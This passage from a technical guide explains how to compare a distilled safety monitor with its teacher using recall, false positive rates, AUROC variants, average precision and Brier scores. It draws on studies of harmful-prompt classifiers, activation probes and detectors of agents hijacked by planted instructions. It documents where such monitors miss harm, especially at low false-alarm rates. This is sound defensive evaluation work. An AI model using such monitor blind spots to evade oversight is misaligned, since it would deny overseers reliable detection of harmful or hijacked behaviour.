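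In a second experiment with larger models and private data, the student scored slightly higher than its teacher on familiar comments (0.974 against 0.969) but much lower on the swapped identity terms (0.854 against 0.954). It gave a score of 0.61 to a harmless sentence about not knowing many Black people and 0.35 to a hostile one about never trusting them, while the teacher gave them 0.16 and 0.79. The researchers had added training examples to prevent this kind of bias. These worked on a test made of short template sentences, where AUROC fell by only 0.001, but AUROC fell by 0.047 when the sentences were surrounded by random filler text.

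Chvasta and colleagues used three AUROCs to locate such errors. One covers only comments that mention a group. Another detects false alarms by comparing harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and it is low when mentioning the group is enough to raise the score. The last compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't, and it is low when the model misses abuse of that group. In the second experiment, the student's average fell only on the false-alarm comparison. For a safety monitor, the groups could be languages, types of harm or kinds of user.

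Small subgroups give unreliable figures. In Ray's data, the 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUROC of 0.84 on office tasks and 0.44, below chance, on tasks in the messaging app Slack. But the Slack tasks included only five harmful goals.

### Count alarms per task

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. If each of n harmless steps has a probability p of raising one, and the steps are independent, then

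chance of at least one false alarm in the task = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of raising at least one, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates. Real steps aren't independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. For example, suppose two monitors each raise 500 false alarms in 1,000 harmless ten-step tasks. One might flag every step of 50 tasks, and the other a single step in each of 500 tasks. If any alarm sends the task to a reviewer, the second monitor creates ten times as much work. In that case, the engineer should calculate recall and FPR from the highest score in each task.

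### A student with higher recall and worse separation

An earlier table compared da Cruz Filho and colleagues' teacher with their Qwen2.5 student. They also tested a DistilBERT student with 66 million parameters on the same 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. They consider it their best student for quality and speed combined. A prompt counts as flagged if any of seven category scores is above 0.5.

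| Monitor | Recall | FPR | d' | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT student | 77.1% | 10.3% | 2.01 | 0.26 |
| Teacher (Llama Guard 3 8B) | 73.6% | 4.8% | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B student | 70.8% | 3.8% | 2.32 | 0.61 |

The sensitivity index d' ranks the monitors in the opposite order from recall. DistilBERT caught 201 more harmful prompts than the teacher but raised 62 false alarms to the teacher's 29. If scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with equal spread, tightening the threshold to match the teacher's false positive rate would cut DistilBERT's recall to about 63%.

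The paper concludes that its students match the teachers on adversarial text. For DistilBERT, the evidence is a set of 3,000 prompts, on which its average F1 is 0.618 and the teacher's is 0.588. All 3,000 prompts are harmful, so the test doesn't penalize a monitor for flagging harmless text. DistilBERT flags text more readily than its teacher, and that alone could explain the result.

The teacher's d' is probably higher than DistilBERT's, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The estimated gap is 0.29, with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.51 if the two monitors' errors are independent. About 95% of the variance in that estimate comes from having only 600 harmless prompts. The Qwen student's d' is 0.02 higher than the teacher's, with an interval of −0.23 to 0.28, so we can't tell from the counts which of the two ranks prompts better.

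Each monitor also has just one published operating point, so unequal spread in harmful and harmless scores could explain part of DistilBERT's deficit, though probably not all of it. For the teacher and DistilBERT to lie on the same ROC curve, harmful scores would need about 3.6 times the spread of harmless ones, which is a slope of 0.28 on the plot of z(H) against z(F). The lowest slope in Cacioli's tests of language models on factual questions was 0.52. With that slope, the teacher's recall at DistilBERT's FPR would be about 80%, which is lower than the 85% expected with equal spread but still above DistilBERT's 77%.

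The sources of the prompts are another problem. The harmful prompts come from benchmarks that the researchers kept out of training, while the harmless ones come from datasets that also supplied training data. The students never saw the test prompts themselves, but training on similar ones may have lowered their FPRs compared with the teacher's. If so, DistilBERT's deficit would be larger on unfamiliar traffic, and the Qwen student might fall behind the teacher.

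### How many cases the test needs

If a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful cases, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. If it flags 900 of 1,000, the interval runs from 88% to 92%. A low FPR has more uncertainty relative to its size. Ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases give an FPR of 1%, with an interval from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the number of false alarms in production could be almost double the estimate.

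A company may need more than an estimate, for example 95% confidence that a threshold flags at most a share α of harmless traffic. The cautious choice is to raise an alarm only above the highest score among m harmless cases. This threshold is still too low if all m scores happen to fall in the lower 1 − α of harmless traffic. For independent cases, the probability of that is (1 − α)^m. It must be no more than δ, the accepted risk of error:

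(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality reverses in the last step because log(1 − α) is negative. With δ = 0.05, the minimums are:

| Highest acceptable FPR | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer cases, even a monitor that raised no false alarms would not meet the standard. The formula comes from Gao's study of alarm policies, in which one test had only 23 harmless cases for setting thresholds, too few to certify even a 10% limit. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' 600 harmless prompts would be enough for a 1% limit but not for 0.1%.

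Testing on only 59 harmless cases, the minimum needed to certify an FPR of at most 5%, also lowers recall. A threshold set at the highest of the 59 scores typically has a true FPR of about 1.2%, and the d' = 3 teacher would catch about 77% of harmful cases at that FPR. With 1,000 harmless cases, the company could allow 38 false alarms and still certify 5%, and recall would be about 89%.

The same arithmetic applies to misses, so certifying 95% recall takes at least 59 harmful cases, even if all of them are flagged. Ray used a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over repeated samples and needs 19 harmful cases. Half of the 35 harmful items were available for setting each threshold, which is fewer than 19. For all 23 judges, the only way to guarantee at most 5% misses was therefore to block everything.

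### Test the difference between the monitors

Because both monitors score the same cases, the engineer should use a paired test, which compares how many cases each monitor alone misses. Suppose the teacher misses 20 of 200 harmful cases and the student misses 30. If 18 of the misses are shared, the teacher alone misses 2 cases and the student alone misses 12. A split that uneven would be unlikely between equally good monitors (p = 0.01). If the monitors share no misses, the split is 20 to 30, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Recall is the same in both situations, so a report also needs to include the number of cases each monitor alone misses.

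For AUROC, the usual paired test is DeLong's. For each harmful case, it calculates the share of harmless cases that score lower, counting ties as half. For each harmless case, it calculates the share of harmful cases that score higher. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC. The tester does this for both monitors and subtracts the student's shares from the teacher's, case by case. If D stands for the differences on n harmful cases and E for those on m harmless cases, then

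standard error of the difference in AUROC = √(var(D)/n + var(E)/m)

When the teacher and student are scored on the same test set, cases that are hard for both largely cancel out of the difference between their AUROCs. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.020 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. With separate test sets, it would be 0.028. The difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

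Da Cruz Filho and colleagues instead calculated a separate interval for each model and drew no conclusion where the intervals overlapped. That avoids false claims, but a paired comparison can show a clear difference even when the separate intervals overlap.

DeLong's test assumes independent cases, but rephrasings of the same attack aren't independent. For example, a test set might contain 100 harmful questions, each reworded ten times. If verdicts on rewordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the confidence interval around 90% recall widens from 88–92% to 85–94%.

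A cluster bootstrap allows for this. The tester draws 100 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the rewordings of each, and calculates the difference between the monitors on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Chen and colleagues resampled original sentences this way because each had several edited versions. The method fails when there are no errors to resample. If no harmless case raised an alarm, every sample has an FPR of zero and the interval contains only zero.

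None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. A student retrained with a different random seed will rank some cases differently. A company that deploys one particular student needs to test that student, but supporting a claim about a compression method requires training students with several seeds and reporting each result. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared training choices using one seed. The small network in that comparison had an FPR of 16.7%, while a network of the same design in their main results had 20.8%. If the seed caused even part of that gap, small differences between single runs are weak evidence that one training choice is better than another.

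### No significant difference is not equivalence

If a test is small enough, almost any two monitors will show no significant difference, so that result can mean little. For example, Ray compared 23 judges on the 132 AgentDojo items, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. The reference judge, Gemma 2 9B, had an AUROC of 0.813, with a 95% interval from 0.718 to 0.908.

Ray compared the other 22 judges with the reference judge using paired DeLong tests. Twenty-two independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 68% of the time, so Ray corrected for the number of comparisons in two ways. No judge was significantly better than the reference under either correction. Llama 3.1 8B, whose AUROC was 0.153 lower than the reference's, was significantly worse under one correction (p = 0.042) but not the other (p = 0.062).

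A claim of equivalence needs a margin set before the test, and the whole interval for the difference has to lie inside that margin. Ray set the margin at ±0.05, and none of the 22 comparisons had an interval inside it. In the median comparison, the difference had to be about 0.10 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ray estimates that a test would need between 269 and 1,977 items to detect a difference of 0.05, depending on the judge. The data therefore show neither that the judges differ nor that they are equally good.

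A company replacing its teacher needs to show only that the student isn't worse by more than an acceptable amount. The lower end of the interval for the student's performance minus the teacher's must therefore stay above minus that amount. AUROC is an awkward unit for this limit. For the d' = 3 teacher, an AUROC loss of 0.05 would raise the FPR at 90% recall from 4.3% to about 20%. The engineer should instead state the acceptable loss as additional missed harmful cases at the FPR the company plans to use, and then collect enough cases to detect a loss of that size.

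## Choose metrics that reveal lost ranking

An engineer who has saved all the scores can calculate many metrics from them, but several would show no difference between a good student monitor and a bad one. The example here has ten test cases, listed in the same order for both monitors, and each monitor raises an alarm when its score is above 0.5.

| Monitor | Scores of the 4 harmful cases | Scores of the 6 harmless cases |
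|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Student | 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 |

The monitors each flag the first three harmful cases and the first harmless one, so they classify all ten cases the same way. Their threshold metrics are therefore equal, but their other metrics differ.

| Metric | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
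| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| FPR | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.958 | 0.625 |
| Recall with no false alarms | 75% | 0% |
| Average precision | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.094 | 0.278 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.311 | 0.888 |

The two AUROCs are as far apart as this operating point allows. With a recall of 75% and an FPR of 1/6, the limits given earlier are 0.625 and 0.958. The student is at the lower limit because it gives its highest score to a harmless case and its lowest to a harmful one. Ten cases can be checked by hand, but they are too few to support conclusions about two real monitors.

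### AUROC and Hand's objection

The teacher correctly ranks 23 of the 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, for an AUROC of 0.958, while the student correctly ranks 15, for an AUROC of 0.625.

AUROC suits comparisons made before anyone has chosen a threshold, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers on datasets of 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three base rates.

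AUROC doesn't measure calibration, and it gives FPRs that no company would accept the same weight as FPRs a company would use. There is also no AUROC value above which a monitor is good enough to deploy, as Van Calster and colleagues point out for medical models.

The statistician David Hand has a deeper objection. If a monitor's scores are calibrated, its AUROC can be written as an average cost. Let c be the relative cost of a false alarm, as in the cost formula given earlier, and R(c) the expected cost per case when the threshold is set at c. Then, in the form that Flores and colleagues give,

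AUROC = 1 − (average of R(c)) / (2π(1 − π))

where π is the base rate and the average runs over values of c drawn from the monitor's own scores. Two monitors with different scores are therefore judged on different mixtures of costs, although the cost of a false alarm has nothing to do with which monitor raised it. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) compares this to choosing the measuring instrument according to the object being measured. Hand's alternative, the H measure, fixes one distribution of costs for all the classifiers in a comparison.

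*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) bases its defense of AUROC on how people choose thresholds. If they choose the share of cases to flag, and every share is equally likely, expected loss is a linear function of AUROC. This matches the formula Gulati and Wunder proved for review budgets. Hand's objection is therefore strong when a monitor decides separately whether to block each exchange, but weak when it fills a queue of unknown length. Even with a queue, few companies would consider every length from 0 to 100% of traffic equally likely.

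### Metrics for low false positive rates

R(F) is the highest recall a monitor can reach with an FPR of at most F. Recall at a fixed FPR is one value of this function, and it suits a company that knows how many false alarms it can accept. In the example, R(0) is 75% for the teacher and 0% for the student. At an FPR of 1/6, the student reaches 75% and the teacher reaches 100%, because the teacher's threshold can drop to 0.35 without another false alarm.

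Fixing the rate matters because a single score per system isn't enough to compare systems running at different rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example from language models that decline questions they might get wrong. One model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

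Recall at a fixed FPR is noisy. With 1,000 harmless test cases, a 1% FPR puts the threshold near the tenth-highest harmless score, so recall depends on where that score happens to fall. It also doesn't measure performance on the rest of the ROC curve.

Partial AUC uses a range of FPRs instead of one:

partial AUC = ∫ R(F) dF, for F from 0 to b

Dividing the partial AUC by b gives the average recall over that range. With b = 1/6, this is 0.75 for the teacher and 0 for the student. The McClish correction rescales the partial AUC so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The teacher then scores 0.86 and the student 0.45. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers that the full AUROC didn't distinguish, although one was clearly better at low FPRs. Partial AUC up to an FPR of 0.1 did distinguish them, and its value didn't change with the base rate.

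Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUC for medical models. They argue that the tolerable error rate in one class depends on the base rate and on the error rate in the other class, so a fixed cut-off has no basis in the consequences of errors. This argument is weaker for a monitor. When one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, nearly all alarms come from harmless traffic, so a limit on FPR is effectively a limit on workload. A company should be able to state the workload that its b represents.

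Partial AUC still concentrates on the upper end of its range. If b is 0.1, FPRs between 1% and 10% make up nine tenths of the width. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, who considered plain AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and recall at one FPR too noisy, plotted FPR on a logarithmic axis and measured the area from a = 0.001 to b = 0.1. Scaled so that a perfect monitor has a value of 1, this is

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ R(F) dF/F, for F from a to b

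Log-space AUROC gives FPRs from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as those from 1% to 10%. The normal-model monitors with d' = 3 and d' = 2 have log-space AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.40, a much wider gap than the one between their ordinary AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.921. Random guessing scores about 0.02 rather than 0.5. All these values change with the FPR limits a and b, so a log-space AUROC means little unless the range is stated.

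The metric needs a lot of harmless data, because with 1,000 harmless cases, half of the area depends on the ten that score highest. The kind of harmless case matters too. Cunningham and colleagues expected much lower FPRs on ordinary traffic than on their test prompts, which were harmless but looked harmful, so an FPR of 1% in that test should correspond to a lower one in use.

### Average precision and the dispute over rare positives

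Average precision goes down the list from the highest score, notes the precision each time it reaches a harmful case, and averages the results:

average precision = (1/n) × Σ (harmful cases scoring at least s_i) / (all cases scoring at least s_i)

Here s_i is the score of the i-th harmful case. *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (2022) gives this formula as the usual estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve. ("X-risk" in the title means a family of training objectives, not existential risk.) The teacher's four precisions are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, which average 0.95. The student's are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/10, which average 0.58. The metric suits a queue that reviewers read from the top.

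Unlike AUROC, it depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the test set contains 666 copies of each harmless case, so that 4 cases in 4,000 are harmful. Neither monitor has changed and the AUROCs are the same as before, but average precision falls to 0.75 for the teacher and 0.0025 for the student. Precision at any operating point follows from recall H, FPR F and the base rate π:

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

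Researchers disagree about whether precision's dependence on class balance is a strength. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that it is. In their smallest example, a classifier has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 40%. Its precision is 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives. Recall, FPR and accuracy are the same in both tests, so a reader who looked only at those would not notice that most of the alarms in the second test are false. An ROC plot can mislead in the same way, because a small FPR looks harmless even when there are so many negatives that it produces many false alarms. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still recommends precision–recall curves for rare classes for this reason.

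Richardson and colleagues reply that the lower precision comes from the dataset, not the classifier. In their simulation, one point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. They also tried to remove the base rate's effect on the area under the precision–recall curve by subtracting the base rate, dividing by it, or rescaling the area. None of these worked, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. Van Calster and colleagues find no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when events are rare. They object that the precision–recall area excludes true negatives, which introduces an unstated judgement about how much each type of error matters.

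Both sides are right about different questions. A reviewer who wants to know how many of the alarms will be false needs precision at the real base rate, because a small FPR alone doesn't determine that. But the base rate may not matter to an engineer who needs to know which of two monitors is better on the same test set. *Resolving power* (2023) recounts a 2006 proof by Davis and Goadrich that the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves agree on the better model whenever one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, as it does for the teacher and student in the example.

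AUROC and average precision can disagree about which monitor is better when the two monitors' ROC curves cross. Suppose there are four harmful cases and six harmless ones. Monitor A ranks three harmful cases first and the fourth last, while monitor B ranks one harmless case first and then all four harmful ones. B has the higher AUROC, 0.83 against 0.75, but A has the higher average precision, 0.85 against 0.68. A is better if reviewers can read only three cases, while B is better if the company must catch all four harmful ones.

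*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. When a harmless case ranks just above a harmful one, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but raises average precision more the higher the pair's scores. In the student's ranking, correcting either mistake raises AUROC by 1/24, but correcting the one at the top (0.90 and 0.70) raises average precision by 0.125, while correcting the one at the bottom (0.20 and 0.05) raises it by 0.011.

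The choice of metric should depend on which errors matter, rather than on rarity alone. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision–recall curve is better for rare classes, and 167 of these cited nothing in support. They recommend AUROC when misses are serious, and average precision when false alarms are serious and people will follow up only the top cases. This advice doesn't quite fit safety monitors, because it assumes that a system will run at a low threshold when misses are serious. A monitor often has both serious misses and a tight limit on alarms, so recall at the planned FPR, or log-space AUROC around it, is a better fit than ordinary AUROC or average precision.

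Average precision can also favour common kinds of harm over rare ones. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever small change to the scores most improved a chosen metric. Using AUROC improved both groups about equally, while using average precision mainly improved the 5% group. In their more realistic procedure, using average precision made the 1% group's ranking worse. On four real datasets, where the groups' base rates were closer, the effect was mild and the results were mixed. A company that uses average precision to choose among several students could pick one that ranks fraud requests well but pathogen requests badly.

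Estimates of the precision–recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare, according to *Resolving power*. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) reports that common software libraries calculate average precision differently, so both monitors' figures should come from the same code.

One proposed repair is precision gain, which *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, includes:

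precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

Substituting the formula for precision reduces this to 1 − F/H, which does not contain the base rate. The result is 0.78 for both monitors at the 0.5 threshold, whether 4 cases in 10 are harmful or 4 in 4,000. But the matching curve also rescales recall in the same way, and the rescaled recall still depends on the base rate. It is simpler to measure H and F on the test set, then calculate precision using the base rate expected in production.

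### Proper scoring rules and what recalibration can repair

Brier and log scores compare each score with the outcome y, which is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = average of (s − y)²

log score = average of −y ln s − (1 − y) ln(1 − s)

The Brier score and log score are both proper scoring rules, so a monitor gets the best expected result by reporting the true probabilities. A monitor that gave every case the base rate of 0.4 would have a Brier score of 0.24 and a log score of 0.673. The student does worse on both, at 0.278 and 0.888, so its outputs, if read as probabilities, are worse than using the base rate for every case.

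A poor Brier score can come from bad calibration, bad ranking or both. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* separates the two with isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with the best-fitting values that never decrease as the original score rises. It does this by giving neighbouring cases that are out of order their average outcome.

Recalibration sets the teacher's five lowest scores, all for harmless cases, to 0 and its three highest, all for harmful cases, to 1. The two in between are out of order, with a harmful case at 0.40 and a harmless one at 0.60, so both become 0.5. The student's six lowest scores include one for a harmful case, at the bottom, so all six become 1/6. Its four highest include one for a harmless case, at the top, so all four become 3/4. The student is left with only two distinct scores, one for each verdict, so its scores add no information to its verdicts.

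| Monitor | Brier score | Removed by recalibration | Left after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.094 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Student | 0.278 | 0.120 | 0.158 |

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration error as the loss that the best possible adjustment of the scores removes, and refinement error as the loss that remains. The student's Brier score exceeds the teacher's by 0.184, and recalibration can remove at most 0.076 of that. The other 0.108 is refinement error, which no new threshold or rescaling will fix.

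The adjustment in Berta and colleagues' definition can be any function, even one that reverses the order, so a monitor that scored every harmless case above every harmful one would have no refinement error and an AUROC of 0. Isotonic regression avoids this problem because it cannot reverse the order. Like a threshold, the adjustment should be fitted on data kept separate from the test cases.

The split between calibration and refinement error also matters while the student is being trained. Berta and colleagues found that the two errors usually reach their minimums at different points, so the version with the lowest validation loss may not be the one that separates the classes best. Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers with only their last layers retrained had validation losses as high as those of much smaller models but ranked the test prompts far better. The validation prompts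 resembled the training data and the test included new attacks, so this mismatch between loss and ranking may reflect the data as much as the metric.

Proper scores depend on the base rate too. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, giving every case a score of 0.001 earns a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks excellent. A scaled version divides the monitor's Brier score by the score of that constant prediction and subtracts the result from 1. It is 0.61 for the teacher and −0.16 for the student. The log score is infinite if a monitor gives exactly 0 to even one harmful case, so it can't be used for judges that return only 0 or 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* reports a solar flare forecast whose log score was infinite for this reason. Proper scores are worth reporting when another part of the system uses the probabilities, for instance by adding two monitors' log-odds or by setting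 a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is.

### Expected cost

In the ten-case example, the earlier cost formula gives 0.10 for both monitors at the 0.5 threshold, whatever the value of c. The loss of ranking shows up when each monitor uses the threshold that minimizes its cost.

| Relative costs | Teacher, best threshold | Student, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs nine times as much (c = 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.06, by flagging everything |
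| Equal costs (c = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A false alarm costs nine times as much (c = 0.9) | 0.01 | 0.04, by flagging nothing |

With unequal costs, the company would do best to ignore the student's scores altogether.

Medical researchers often report net benefit instead. At a probability threshold t, net benefit is πH − (1 − π)F × t/(1 − t). When c = t, net benefit and expected cost rank monitors in the same order.

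If c is uncertain, the cost can be averaged. Taking every c from 0 to 1 as equally likely, with the threshold set at c, gives half the Brier score. To restrict the average to plausible values, from a to b, Flores and colleagues use clipping, which moves any value below a up to a and any value above b down to b. If s' and y' are the clipped score and outcome, then

average cost = [average of (y − s')² − average of (y − y')²] / (2(b − a))

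For c between 0.1 and 0.3, this is 0.05 for the teacher, 0.19 for the student and 0.12 for flagging everything. Restricting the range can change which model scores best. In Flores and colleagues' breast cancer example, one of four models had the worst overall Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the lowest cost over the thresholds doctors consider for preventive treatment (1.66% to 3%).

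Expected cost is the most direct metric for a decision, but its inputs are the hardest to supply. It needs a base rate and an estimate of the harm from a miss, and nobody has a good estimate for one missed bioweapons request. The averaged version also treats the scores as probabilities, so a badly calibrated student should be recalibrated first, or its poor calibration will be mistaken for poor ranking.

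### Agreement with the teacher

A tester without labels can still measure how closely the student follows the teacher. Spearman's rank correlation does this for the order of the cases. If d is the difference between a case's two ranks and there are N cases without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

In the example, Σd² is 42 and ρ is 0.75. A second student reverses the teacher's order among the harmful cases and among the harmless ones, but each class keeps the same positions in the list. Its ρ is only 0.24, and four of its ten verdicts flip. Yet it matches the teacher's AUROC, average precision and recall at every FPR, because exchanging cases within a class doesn't change these metrics. A third student swaps the teacher's one misordered pair. Its agreement with the teacher is also imperfect (ρ = 0.99), but it separates the classes better, with an AUROC of 1.

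Agreement measures how much the ranking changed, but only labels can show whether a change is a loss, a gain or neither. When harm is rare, even high agreement can hide a large loss. Suppose a teacher ranks all 1,000 harmful exchanges at the top of a list of a million, and a student moves them to the bottom and keeps the rest in the same order. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.994, but the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

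Flips and total variation have the same limit. All of these measures help find the cases whose outputs changed most, which are the ones to label first.

### Match the metric to the use

| Use of the score | Main metric | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking at a fixed threshold | Recall and FPR at that threshold, or expected cost | Recall at nearby FPRs |
| First stage of a cascade | Recall at the FPR the second stage can handle | Recall of both stages together |
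| Review queue of known length | Recall among the cases people will read | Precision at the production base rate |
| Review queue of unknown length | AUROC, or average precision if only the top matters | Results for each type of harm |
| Threshold that may move within a known range | Partial or log-space AUROC over that range | Whether the ROC curves cross |
| Scores read as probabilities | Brier or log score, split into its two parts | A plot of scores against observed frequencies |
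| No labels yet | Rank correlation and flips, to choose cases for labelling | Nothing can be concluded about loss |

For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues ask for AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the scores in each class. A report on a compressed monitor needs more detail at low FPRs. At a minimum, it should give the following for both teacher and student:

- recall at the planned FPR and at the lowest and highest FPRs the company might use, with an interval for the paired difference
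- AUROC, and the ROC curves with FPR on a logarithmic axis
- precision and the number of alarms expected at the production base rate
- the Brier score before and after recalibration, if anything downstream reads the scores as probabilities
- the numbers of harmful and harmless test cases, and where they came from

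## When AUROC hides a loss at low false positive rates

A monitor with an excellent AUROC can be useless as an alarm, because AUROC covers every threshold and a company with a tight limit on false alarms can use only the strictest ones. An engineer who stops trusting recall at one threshold and switches to AUROC may therefore rely on a score that includes thresholds the company can't use. Most of the evidence here comes from safety monitors and similar detectors, but hardly any of it compares a teacher with a compressed student.

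### How little of the curve a company uses

AUROC is the average recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up a hundredth of that average, so a monitor that catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1% can still have an AUROC of 0.99. The upper limit on AUROC given earlier, 1 − F(1 − H), can be rearranged into a guarantee about the recall H at an FPR of F:

H ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/F

| AUROC | Guaranteed recall at 1% FPR | At 5% FPR | At 20% FPR |
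|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | none | 75% |
| 0.98 | none | 60% | 90% |
| 0.99 | none | 80% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |

Real monitors usually do much better than this, but the AUROC doesn't show by how much. The earlier student whose harmful scores have half the teacher's spread has the same AUROC and 90% recall as the d' = 3 teacher. But at a 1% FPR it catches 53% of harmful exchanges while the teacher catches 75%, and at a 0.1% FPR it catches 7% while the teacher catches 46%. An engineer who checked only AUROC and recall at the old threshold would have missed this loss.

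The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the version, for probes that score a model's internal states token by token. Recall was 52% at a 10% FPR, 32% at 5% and 12% at 1%. If the scores followed the normal model with equal spread, even an AUROC of 0.83 would give about 16% recall at a 1% FPR. The measured 12% is lower, so the top of the ranking is worse than the AUROC suggests.

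### Easy harmless cases and missing costs

Adding easy harmless cases to a test set raises AUROC without improving the monitor. Suppose a monitor separates harmful cases from hard harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.80 and always scores easy harmless cases below harmful ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.90 if half the harmless cases are hard, and 0.98 if only one in ten is. Recall at a fixed FPR rises for the same reason, so measuring either one properly requires a mix of harmless cases like the one in production.

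*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that look for AI agents that have followed instructions an attacker planted in the data they read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, and with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks moved the number of false alarms per caught attack between about 8 and 25. A language-model monitor, tested on a different benchmark, had a higher AUROC of 0.930, but with its standard decision rule its precision would still be only 9.6% at the same attack rate.

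Whether 12 false alarms per attack is too many depends on what an alarm does. A bank might be willing to have staff read 13 session logs to find one hijacked agent, but it might not let the same detector, with the same AUROC of 0.879, stop 12 customers' transactions for each attack it prevents.

### Gao's test of alarm policies

Gao, whose minimum sample sizes appeared earlier, examined what happens when a developer turns scores like these into alarms. The study has four settings:

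- detecting high-stakes conversations, with McKenzie and colleagues' data
- predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything
- predicting whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out, on the AgentDojo benchmark
- predicting whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task, on ST-WebAgentBench

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that reads the available text, a probe on the model's activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate data so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate would stay below 5% or 10% on similar cases. The table gives recall on the test data, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

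| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Text | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes conversations | Joint | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| Refusals | Joint | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Hijacked agents | Probe | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
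| Hijacked agents | Joint | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Browser agents | Probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On high-stakes conversations, the joint monitor's AUROC is 0.018 higher than the text monitor's, but at the 5% threshold it catches 26 percentage points more (95% interval 15 to 43). A company that replaced the joint monitor with the text monitor and looked only at AUROC would think it had lost little. The comparison isn't exact because the two monitors' actual false-alarm rates differ. At the 10% threshold, the gap shrinks to 8 points, with an interval that includes zero.

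The monitor's 64% recall, despite an AUROC of 0.957, is probably due more to the small calibration set than to a failure of AUROC. Gao had only 69 harmless conversations for setting the threshold, so the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate had to be the highest score among them, and the actual false-positive rate was 0.7%. A monitor with the same AUROC and normally distributed scores with equal variance in both classes would have about 48% recall at that rate, so this one did better than its AUROC suggests. More harmless data would allow a lower threshold.

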